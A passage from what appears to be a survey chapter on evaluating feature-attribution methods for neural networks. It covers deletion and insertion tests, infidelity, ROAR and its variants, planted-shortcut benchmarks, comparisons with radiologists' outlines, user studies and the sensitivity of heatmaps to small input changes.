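Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model might output 0.6 if x1 or x2 is present, plus 0.4 if x3 is present. With all three present, the output is 1. Removing x1 doesn't change the output, because x2 is still there, while removing x3 lowers it by 0.4, so comprehensiveness ranks x3 higher. But x1 alone gives 0.6 and x3 alone gives 0.4, so sufficiency ranks x1 higher.

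### Infidelity

Deletion curves use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also checks their size. It treats the scores φ as slopes, uses them to predict how much the output will fall when the input changes by I, and averages the squared error over many such changes:

infidelity = E[ ( Σ_i I_i·φ_i − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

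Lower values are better. For a method whose scores are contributions, such as integrated gradients, one first divides each score by the difference between the input and the baseline.

The result depends on which changes the user tries. Suppose we set either x1 or x2 to zero, with equal probability, in the example network at (2, 1). The gradient, (0, 1.5), predicts no fall when x1 goes to zero, but the output falls by 2.5. It predicts the fall for x2 exactly, so its infidelity is (6.25 + 0)/2 ≈ 3.1. Occlusion's scores, converted to slopes, are (1.25, 1.5) and predict both falls exactly. If we instead lower one variable by 0.1, the gradient is exactly right and occlusion is slightly wrong.

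Yeh and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to single inputs, occlusion for setting single inputs to zero, and Shapley values for setting random groups of inputs to zero, if the groups are drawn with KernelSHAP's weights. Users can therefore use infidelity to find the method that best predicts the effect of a given kind of change, but they have to choose the kind of change on other grounds.

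### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar image

When deleting part of an input lowers the network's score, the network may have lost the evidence it relied on, or it may be responding to an input unlike its training data, such as a photograph full of grey dots.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal pictures fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.5%, so the pictures still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network couldn't use it.

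This problem affects insertion more than deletion, because insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that on average 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled the training data. They suggest that insertion mainly rewards maps that produce familiar images in few steps.

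### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set, and measure their accuracy on the matching test set.

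Accuracy should fall more when the attribution is better. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet, Food 101 (pictures of dishes) and Birdsnap (birds), training five networks for each altered dataset. They also included two controls that don't depend on the model, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which detects edges. The table gives the accuracy in percent after replacing 90% of the pixels.

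| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels replaced | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Sobel filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

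The three basic methods did worse than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of the image, didn't help. When it was applied to gradients, accuracy on Food 101 was still 83.1%, barely below the original. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the scores, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random. If a pixel's slope is +3 in one copy and −3 in another, the two average to zero in SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give the pixel a high score.

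The basic methods failed partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed scores, so a pixel with a large negative slope counted as one of the least important. Under this ranking, the methods did worse than random. Squaring the scores made them slightly better than random, which is still a weak result.

### What retraining changes

ROAR does not test the network the user wants explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

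An experiment that Hooker and colleagues present in favour of ROAR illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 variables, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested a bad ranking that put the other twelve first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as variables were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative variables started to be removed. But all 16 variables shared the same noise, so the best linear model uses the twelve as suppressor variables, giving them some weight to cancel the noise in the other four. The ranking was wrong about the data, as ROAR showed, but the test without retraining detected the original model's real reliance on the twelve.

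Redundant inputs cause a similar problem. If only one of two identical inputs is removed, the retrained network can use the other, so accuracy doesn't fall until both are gone, even when the attribution is correct. This may be why removing many inputs has no effect with some methods. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing up to 70% of the pixels, as ranked by DeepSHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, didn't reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

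The retrained network can also infer the class from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which a network must classify an object as being on the left or the right. If an attribution correctly ranks the object's pixels highest, deleting them leaves a gap whose position reveals the answer. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the attribution scores poorly under ROAR. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, which show where pixels were removed but contain no colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

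The shape of the removed region affects accuracy after retraining, even when the mask is unrelated to the class. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random controls on bird photographs, each removing 90% of the image. Retrained networks were 62.0% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered and 5.3% accurate when they formed a single rectangle. Scattered removal leaves nearby pixels from which a network can infer the missing ones.

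ROAR therefore favours blurry maps, whose top pixels form solid patches. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of various methods without using the model, so the blurring couldn't add any information about it. Even so, it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tend to remove whole objects, whereas their random control removed scattered pixels. It is unknown how much of the large gap between these methods and the control would remain if the control removed random patches instead.

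### ROAD and F-Fidelity

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD (RemOve And Debias) to make it hard to tell which pixels were removed. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adds a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each get 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on each other, so ROAD solves the equations for all of them together.

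ROAD skips retraining because its filled-in images are more like the data the original network was trained on. When the most important pixels were removed first on CIFAR-10, the rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. The rankings from removing the most important pixels first and from removing the least important first were also more similar, with a correlation of 0.58 instead of 0.01.

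However, a test can rank methods consistently without ranking them accurately. ROAD also still gives better scores to blurry maps. Blurring improved the ROAD results in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

F-Fidelity, from Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), first adapts the network to missing inputs by fine-tuning it on images with randomly chosen parts removed, up to a fixed share of the image. The test then removes a random selection of the highest-scoring inputs, never more than that share. Because the training masks are random, they can't reveal the class, and one fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method, although it differs slightly from the original network.

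To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, assuming that more noise makes it worse. On CIFAR-100, they then correlated the order by noise level with the order from each metric when important pixels were removed. In their setup, a correlation of −1 means perfect agreement and +1 means a complete reversal.

| Explanation with noise added | Deletion, no retraining | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
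|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, deletion and ROAR gave better scores to the noisier maps. For deletion without retraining, a likely reason is that scattered gaps disturb a network more than one compact hole does. F-Fidelity did better, but not perfectly. The experiment shows that F-Fidelity can detect added noise, which is easier than deciding between two reasonable methods.

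### Whether the metrics agree

Tomsett and colleagues applied several metrics to the same maps. They used one network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector. When they removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input scored best if they filled the gaps with the average colour, but SHAP scored best if they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, the order was reversed, with even the edge detector among the best and gradient times input last.

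They trace part of this reversal to details of the test. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas removes little information. Gradient times input and SHAP produce negative scores, so deleting the "least important" pixels first meant deleting those with the most negative scores rather than those with scores near zero.

The rankings also varied from image to image. Agreement between images was at most 0.48, on a scale where 1 means every image gives the same ranking and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. The method that scores best on average over 10,000 images may therefore not produce the best map for a particular image.

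*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement, though only between some metrics. It compared 13 attribution methods on four document-processing models and eight datasets, using 17 metrics. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately to strongly, but Saifullah and colleagues judged infidelity with a noisy baseline to be unreliable. Occlusion scored as the most faithful method overall, which is not very surprising because many of the metrics also replace inputs and record the change in output.

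*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) correlates a new metric with older ones. The new metric's correlation with infidelity, one of the older metrics, was only 0.12 across all the data, but 0.43 among four methods compared on the same dataset, model and data split. The second figure is the relevant one for choosing a method, but it is still low enough that the two metrics could easily rank different methods first.

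Even within one metric, the ranking of methods can depend on the replacement value. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods with 11 replacement values on a ResNet-50 and found that the deletion ranking changed considerably. They also prove that the optimal method depends on the replacement even for a linear model. If the test sets inputs to zero, the output changes by slope times value, so gradient times input is optimal. If the test adds noise of the same size to every input, only the slope matters, so the plain gradient is optimal. Insertion rankings were more stable, but this is only slightly reassuring because much of the score comes from off-distribution images.

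### Choosing a test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these metrics disagree because "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that those choices must depend on the purpose of the explanation. In the United States, for instance, a lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons. The notice lists only a few, so a test of a short list suits it better than the area under a whole deletion curve.

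| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does this network's output depend on the top-ranked inputs? | Deletion or comprehensiveness |
| Are those inputs enough to produce the output? | Insertion or sufficiency |
| Do the scores predict the size of a change in output? | Infidelity, with the kind of change that matters to the user |
| Do the top-ranked inputs hold information about the label that a new network can't get elsewhere? | ROAR |

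For the first two questions, the replacement, like any baseline, should represent what "missing" means in the application. A useful check is to run the network on an input made entirely of replacement values. Picard and colleagues found that with most of the usual values the network still confidently predicted some class, so those values didn't work as missing input. Saifullah and colleagues compare candidates by replacing randomly chosen parts of the test inputs and measuring how far performance falls. A small fall suggests that the replacement doesn't disrupt the network's predictions, but it can also mean that the replacement removes too little. Picard and colleagues found this trade-off between avoiding disruption and removing enough information in all the existing values they tested. Inpainting has the same problem because it can restore the evidence the user wanted to remove.

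No replacement value for deleted inputs is clearly best, so a user should repeat the test with at least two values and report all the results. If the better attribution method changes with the replacement value, the test doesn't show which method to use. If the network can be fine-tuned, F-Fidelity makes the result depend less on how the original network handles deleted inputs.

A score on any metric means little without a random ranking for comparison. In the ROAR experiment, removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by gradient lowered ImageNet accuracy by ten percentage points, while removing the same share at random lowered it by thirteen. The random masks should also have the same shape as the real ones. Scattered random pixels are too easy to beat for a method that highlights solid patches, so a fairer control is to move the patches to random positions or use the heatmap of a different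 image.

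## Testing against known answers and with human users

Deletion tests depend on how a network responds to damaged inputs, and ROAR tests a different network from the one the user wants explained. Researchers can avoid damaged inputs by training a network for which they know the right answer. They alter the training data so that the network can succeed only by using a particular mark, confirm that it uses the mark, and check whether the attribution highlights it. Because they train this network for the test, the results apply to a user's own network only if the two are similar.

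### How to plant an answer

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect cancer on X-rays, and one clinic stamps the time on its images. Stamping only the cancer images would not guarantee that the network uses the stamp, since it could still diagnose from the tissue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by making the original content unreliable. With two classes, the procedure is:

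1. Keep each image's label with probability r, and flip it otherwise.
2. Add the mark to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
4. Compute the share of the attribution, in absolute value, that falls on the mark's region.

A network that does not use the mark has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. If r is 0.5, a network with 95% accuracy must rely almost entirely on the mark, so nearly all of the attribution should fall on the mark's region. This also applies to images without the mark, because the network can recognise the negative class by the mark's absence.

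The gradient can fail such a test on the example network. Suppose x2 is always 0, and x1 is 0 in one class and 2 in the other, so only x1 can separate the classes. At (2, 0) the effect of x1 has saturated, so the gradient assigns all the attribution to x2, and someone using it to find the shortcut would look at the wrong variable. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) assigns all the attribution to x1.

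### Marks in bird photographs and beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on pairs of similar bird species with r = 0.5. The mark was a watermark, a blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. They compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70% of runs where test accuracy exceeded 95%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have had 40% of its attribution there. No method consistently came close to 100%.

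The maps revealed a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence decided the class. A method that hides parts of the image can remove a watermark but can't add one. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, although people most need help with marks they would otherwise overlook.

In another experiment, they raised r so that the birds themselves carried some information. With r = 0.8, a perfect classifier is 50% accurate with neither the birds nor the mark, at most 80% accurate with the birds alone, and 100% accurate with the mark. The mark therefore adds 50 points if it is added first and at least 20 if it is added after the birds. The average is at least 35 of the 50 points, so the mark's Shapley share is at least 70%. In many of the maps, the mark's share was below the corresponding minimum. This is weaker evidence against the maps than the result for r = 0.5,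 because the Shapley share divides accuracy over a dataset, while a map divides one prediction.

For text, Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews with random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their network had an attention layer, which gives each word a weight that some researchers read as an attribution. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over 11 training runs. The weights could be low because the attention layer receives each word already combined with its context, so information about an article may reach the output through a neighbouring word. Even so, someone reading the weights would miss that the network relied on the articles.

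### Pasted objects and coloured shapes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested attribution methods by comparing two networks. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. They trained one network to name the object and the other to name the scene. Greying out the scenes reduced the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 9.8%, while removing the objects raised it slightly, to 95.5%. The object network showed the reverse pattern. A good method should therefore give the object much more attribution in the object network than in the scene network.

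Among the attribution methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Yang and Kim also checked how often a pasted object in the scene network received less attribution than the scenery it covered, as it should. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on this test. In a third test, Yang and Kim added a dog and adjusted its pixels until it hardly changed the network's output. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog's region much more attribution than before in over 80% of the images.

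Zhou and colleagues object that when an object and a scene both predict the label, a network may use only the scene, so the object can't be assumed to deserve attribution. This objection applies to a further experiment, in which Yang and Kim put a dog in every image of some scene classes. They had already partly answered it by measuring how much the network relied on the dog. When the dog appeared in only one class, bamboo forests, removing it lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in all ten classes, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in reliance, whereas the other attribution methods' scores changed much less.

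Grad-CAM came last in a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Their images show three to ten computer-generated shapes on a grey surface, and the network answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Only the sphere can supply the answer, so the attribution should fall on it. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. The table gives the average share of the attribution on the object the question asks about, on the same object when it covers more than about 6% of the image, and on all objects together.

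| Method | Right object | Right object, if large | Any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Object size probably explains part of the disagreement about Grad-CAM. Its coarse grid can't outline a small sphere, and its score tripled for large objects. Yang and Kim scaled their objects to between a third and a half of the scene. They also measured how much the attribution changed between networks, so a blurry map could score well as long as it changed.

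The scores come from each method's best settings, which Arras and colleagues chose on the benchmark itself. Ordinary users can't tune a method this way because they have no known answer to check against. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline and 0.27 with a black one. The grey baseline nearly matches the grey surface, so the surface gets almost no attribution whatever the network does there, just as black pixels get none with a black baseline. Some of the method's success at avoiding the background therefore comes from its formula.

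The ranking also conflicts with earlier tests. Guided backpropagation did better than the gradient here, although it failed the weight-randomisation check that the gradient passed. The best version of LRP used the positive-only rule in its hidden layers, and Sixt and colleagues had found that this rule gives nearly the same map for every class. Arras and colleagues suspect that tests with randomised or retrained networks are too far from the real prediction task. They also suspect that the convergence Sixt and colleagues found may matter only in networks much deeper than their own, which had 12 layers. Samek helped to develop LRP, so he had an interest in the outcome.

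Both results can be right. In this benchmark, the network receives the question with the image, and the question changes which hidden units are active. A map can therefore change with the question even if it would look the same for the answers "metal" and "rubber". The benchmark tests whether a map finds the object the network needed, but it doesn't compare maps for different answers to the same question. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that evaluations have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

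### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted two invented tokens, #0 and #1, in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Depending on the setup, a single token indicated the label, a token indicated it only if another special token was also present, or the order of the two tokens determined it. The altered examples increased each dataset by 20%, and the rest of the data stayed realistic.

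Two checks confirmed that the networks trained on the altered data used the shortcut. On new examples whose labels followed the planted rule, these networks averaged over 99.9% accuracy, while networks trained on the original data got 50%. The shortcut was therefore necessary and sufficient for success on those examples.

The score is precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. It counts only the top token for the simplest shortcut and the top two for the others. The table shows the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. BERT is a transformer-based language network, and an LSTM is the older kind mentioned earlier.

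| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of each token's vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of each token's vector | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but turn them into scores differently. Networks represent each token as a list of numbers, so each token has many slopes, which the user must combine into one score. Slopes with opposite signs cancel when averaged, as they do in SmoothGrad, but not when the score is the length of the gradient vector. For BERT, this choice made the difference between the best method in the table and one of the worst.

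A method that did well on an easy shortcut could do poorly on harder ones. For the LSTM, gradient times input found the single-token shortcut every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews when the shortcut required a second token. Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient vector to find simple token shortcuts in BERT. They ran each test on one trained network, so their figures don't show how much the results would vary after retraining.

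### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

In all of these tests, the researchers knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class in each of three datasets: hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on a mark if adding it moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the marked class. For a network to count as clean, that share had to stay below 10% for every mark.

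They used SSIM, where 1 means identical, to measure how similar each map was to an ideal map that showed only the mark. The next table gives the results for the tag. Every map in it was computed on tagged images.

| Method | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, clean network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
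| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

These are similarity scores, so 0.76 doesn't mean that 76% of images produced a false alarm. But they show how hard it would be to tell the two kinds of network apart. On the dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. A user who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that the network relied on it when it didn't.

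The maps highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it, and results for the stripes were similar. When a network relied on the blur, the maps did not reliably show this, even to someone who knew about the blur. A blurred background has no outline of its own, so highlighting it looks much like highlighting an ordinary background.

Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user who had never seen the tag by comparing the two kinds of network's maps on images without it. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. By their rule of thumb, the lower range means weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But two clean networks trained separately would also give somewhat different maps, and a user usually has no clean network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares networks with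 and without a shortcut, argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

A user who already suspects a tag can test it more directly than with a heatmap, by adding the tag to some images, removing it from others and checking whether the predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues sorted their networks this way. Heatmaps are most needed for shortcuts that nobody suspects, but to find one, the user has to pick an image that contains it, generate the heatmap for the class it predicts and recognise what the heatmap highlights. The LIME explanation that revealed the word "Posting" in the atheism classifier met all of these conditions, and it helped that a word is easy to read.

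Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before explaining the real network, users train another one that has to use a known mark and check that the planned method finds it. The mark should resemble the artefacts they are worried about, since a method that finds a watermark may still miss blur. *AttributionLab* (2023) goes further and uses entirely synthetic settings. These allow users to examine a method closely before deployment, though they may look primitive next to real datasets.

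### Radiologists' outlines

For medical images, researchers often use an expert's drawing in place of a planted answer. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods with two radiologists' outlines of ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. A separate group outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

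They measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. They also measured the hit rate, which is how often the highest-scoring point, or the point a radiologist chose as most representative, lies inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network generally did best, but its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% worse (15.0% to 43.2%).

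The averages combine very different results for individual findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists', while for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% better. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. It did better when the network was more confident.

Comparing a map with human-drawn outlines measures plausibility, or whether the map highlights what a person would consider relevant, rather than faithfulness. Suppose a network detects lung lesions only from a hospital tag. A faithful map would highlight the tag and score zero because it missed the lesion, while a map that always highlighted the lesion would score perfectly and hide the network's reliance on the tag. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) therefore lists using human annotations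 as ground truth as one of its logic traps.

For example, the network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the Grad-CAM maps for these devices had an overlap of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357. Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to trace a thin tube, or the network may have recognised these patients by something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor localisation could come from either the network or the method. A poor match still gives a hospital reason to investigate, because the map would mislead a doctor in either case.

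Researchers still use these measures. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a chest X-ray classifier with built-in explanations, reports hit rates against the same outlines. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. They judged that 95% matched the expected abnormality at least partly and that 9% showed attention to artefacts. All 100 came from correctly classified images, so the review can't show whether the heatmaps would help anyone notice a wrong prediction.

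### Whether heatmaps help people

A heatmap could be faithful and still be useless to the person reading it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heatmaps help people catch a classifier's errors. They recruited 320 lay users and showed each of them 30 scored images with the network's label and its confidence. Users had to decide whether the label was correct. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw one kind of explanation:

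- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the class score;
- a map from a program that marks the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier;
- three similar training images from the predicted class.

The images included some that the network classified correctly, some that it misclassified, and adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. The table gives the users' average accuracy in percent.

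| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, users' performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of heatmap, but they did significantly better with similar training images than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, users did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar images than with no explanation. Highlighting a dog's ears does little to help a lay user who can't tell the two breeds apart.

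Heatmaps looked more helpful on ordinary ImageNet photographs, without the adversarial ones. Nguyen and colleagues weighted the images by how often each kind occurs in the dataset. Accepting every label above a fixed confidence threshold was correct 80.8% of the time. Users who saw only the confidence were correct 84.8% of the time, and those with heatmaps up to 88.8%. But one of the heatmap groups saw a map that ignored the classifier, and that group also beat the fixed threshold by at least six points. At least part of the benefit may therefore come from pointing at the object rather than from explaining the network.

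Nguyen and colleagues also found that the pointing game (another name for the hit rate) and two overlap measures correlated poorly with how well users performed, so the method that scores best against human-drawn boxes may not help people most.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. The same attribution method could differ widely between scenarios in how much it helped participants understand the system. Adebayo and colleagues cite a user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

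Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. They warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. People without a warning gave a classifier that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made them more cautious, but 3 is still the middle of the scale. Among people who had received the warning, the medians were the same. Only those who could test named concepts, such as the tag, gave the faulty classifier a median of 2.

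A later trial with doctors reports a much larger benefit. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to about one, and reading time fell by about a quarter. However, the radiologists had already seen the images when they got the heatmaps, and people tend to be faster and more accurate on a second reading. The heatmaps also showed them where the network had found something suspicious, which could help even if it explained nothing about the network's reasoning.

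A trial can separate these effects by randomising the order of the readings and adding two comparison groups. One group would see the network's prediction without a heatmap. The other would see a map that marks the suspicious area but doesn't depend on the network, like the conspicuous-object map in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. The cases should also include enough wrong predictions to show whether heatmaps help doctors reject them or make doctors more likely to accept them.

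## Checking stability across inputs, retrained networks and methods

A heatmap is a poor guide for a doctor if it moves to another part of a scan after an invisible change in the image, or whenever the hospital retrains its network or someone switches to another attribution method. Some of these changes are errors, but others occur because the heatmaps are correct answers to slightly different questions.

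### Small changes in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation of one input should stay roughly constant nearby. Otherwise nobody can use it to predict how the model behaves around that input. Yeh and colleagues, who introduced infidelity, also proposed a measure of this, maximum sensitivity. It is the largest change in the scores φ for any input y within a distance r of x:

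maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. In the example network, the second hidden unit switches on at x1 = 1.25 when x2 is 1. The table compares two inputs, one on each side of that point.

| Input | Output | Gradient | SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.24, 1) | 3.48 | 2, 1 | 1.01, 1.25 | 2.48, 1.00 |
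| (1.26, 1) | 3.50 | 0, 1.5 | 0.98, 1.25 | 2.50, 1.00 |

The output hardly changes, but the gradient's score for x1 drops from 2 to 0. The other two methods are stable here because they average slopes over many points.

Low sensitivity doesn't mean that the scores are right. The gradient is (0, 1.5) everywhere within a distance of 0.72 from (2, 1), so its maximum sensitivity at that point is zero for any r below 0.72. It still misses the effect of setting x1 to 0. A method that gave every variable the same score for every input would also have zero sensitivity.

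The jump in the table comes from the curvature of the network's function. If a smooth function's input changes by a small amount δ, its gradient changes by about H·δ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Where the curvature is high, a tiny step can change the gradient a lot while barely changing the output. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, so all its curvature is in the creases where the pieces meet. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at every crease. Sarpong and Commey attribute this geometric explanation to Dombrowski and colleagues.

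Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such jumps in image classifiers, using CIFAR-10 and 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They looked for the altered picture whose attribution differed most from the original's, while keeping the change to each pixel too small for a person to notice and the predicted class the same. One version of the search lowered the ranking of the pixels with the highest attribution, and another moved the centre of the heatmap as far as possible.

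The heatmaps from the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients could all change dramatically when an image was altered to disrupt them. Integrated gradients is affected because changing the input moves the whole line from the baseline, and in a deep network the new line can cross many different creases. These worst cases matter if someone might tamper with an image, but they don't show how much ordinary measurement error would change a heatmap. People can also build a model whose attributions hide which features it uses, so a stable and reassuring attribution is weak evidence about a model from an untrusted source.

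### Fragile attributions and fragile networks

A test that only requires the same predicted class allows large changes in the output. A network's confidence could fall from 99% to 51% without changing its prediction, and an attribution that stayed the same would then be suspicious. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) therefore compare an input only with nearby inputs that also receive a similar raw score for the predicted class. They then average the length of the difference between the attributions. To produce these inputs, they train a small generative network for each image, because simple noise does not reliably produce suitable ones. In one of their examples, random changes of up to 0.05 per pixel altered the predicted class about half the time, and changes of up to 0.06 did so 85% of the time.

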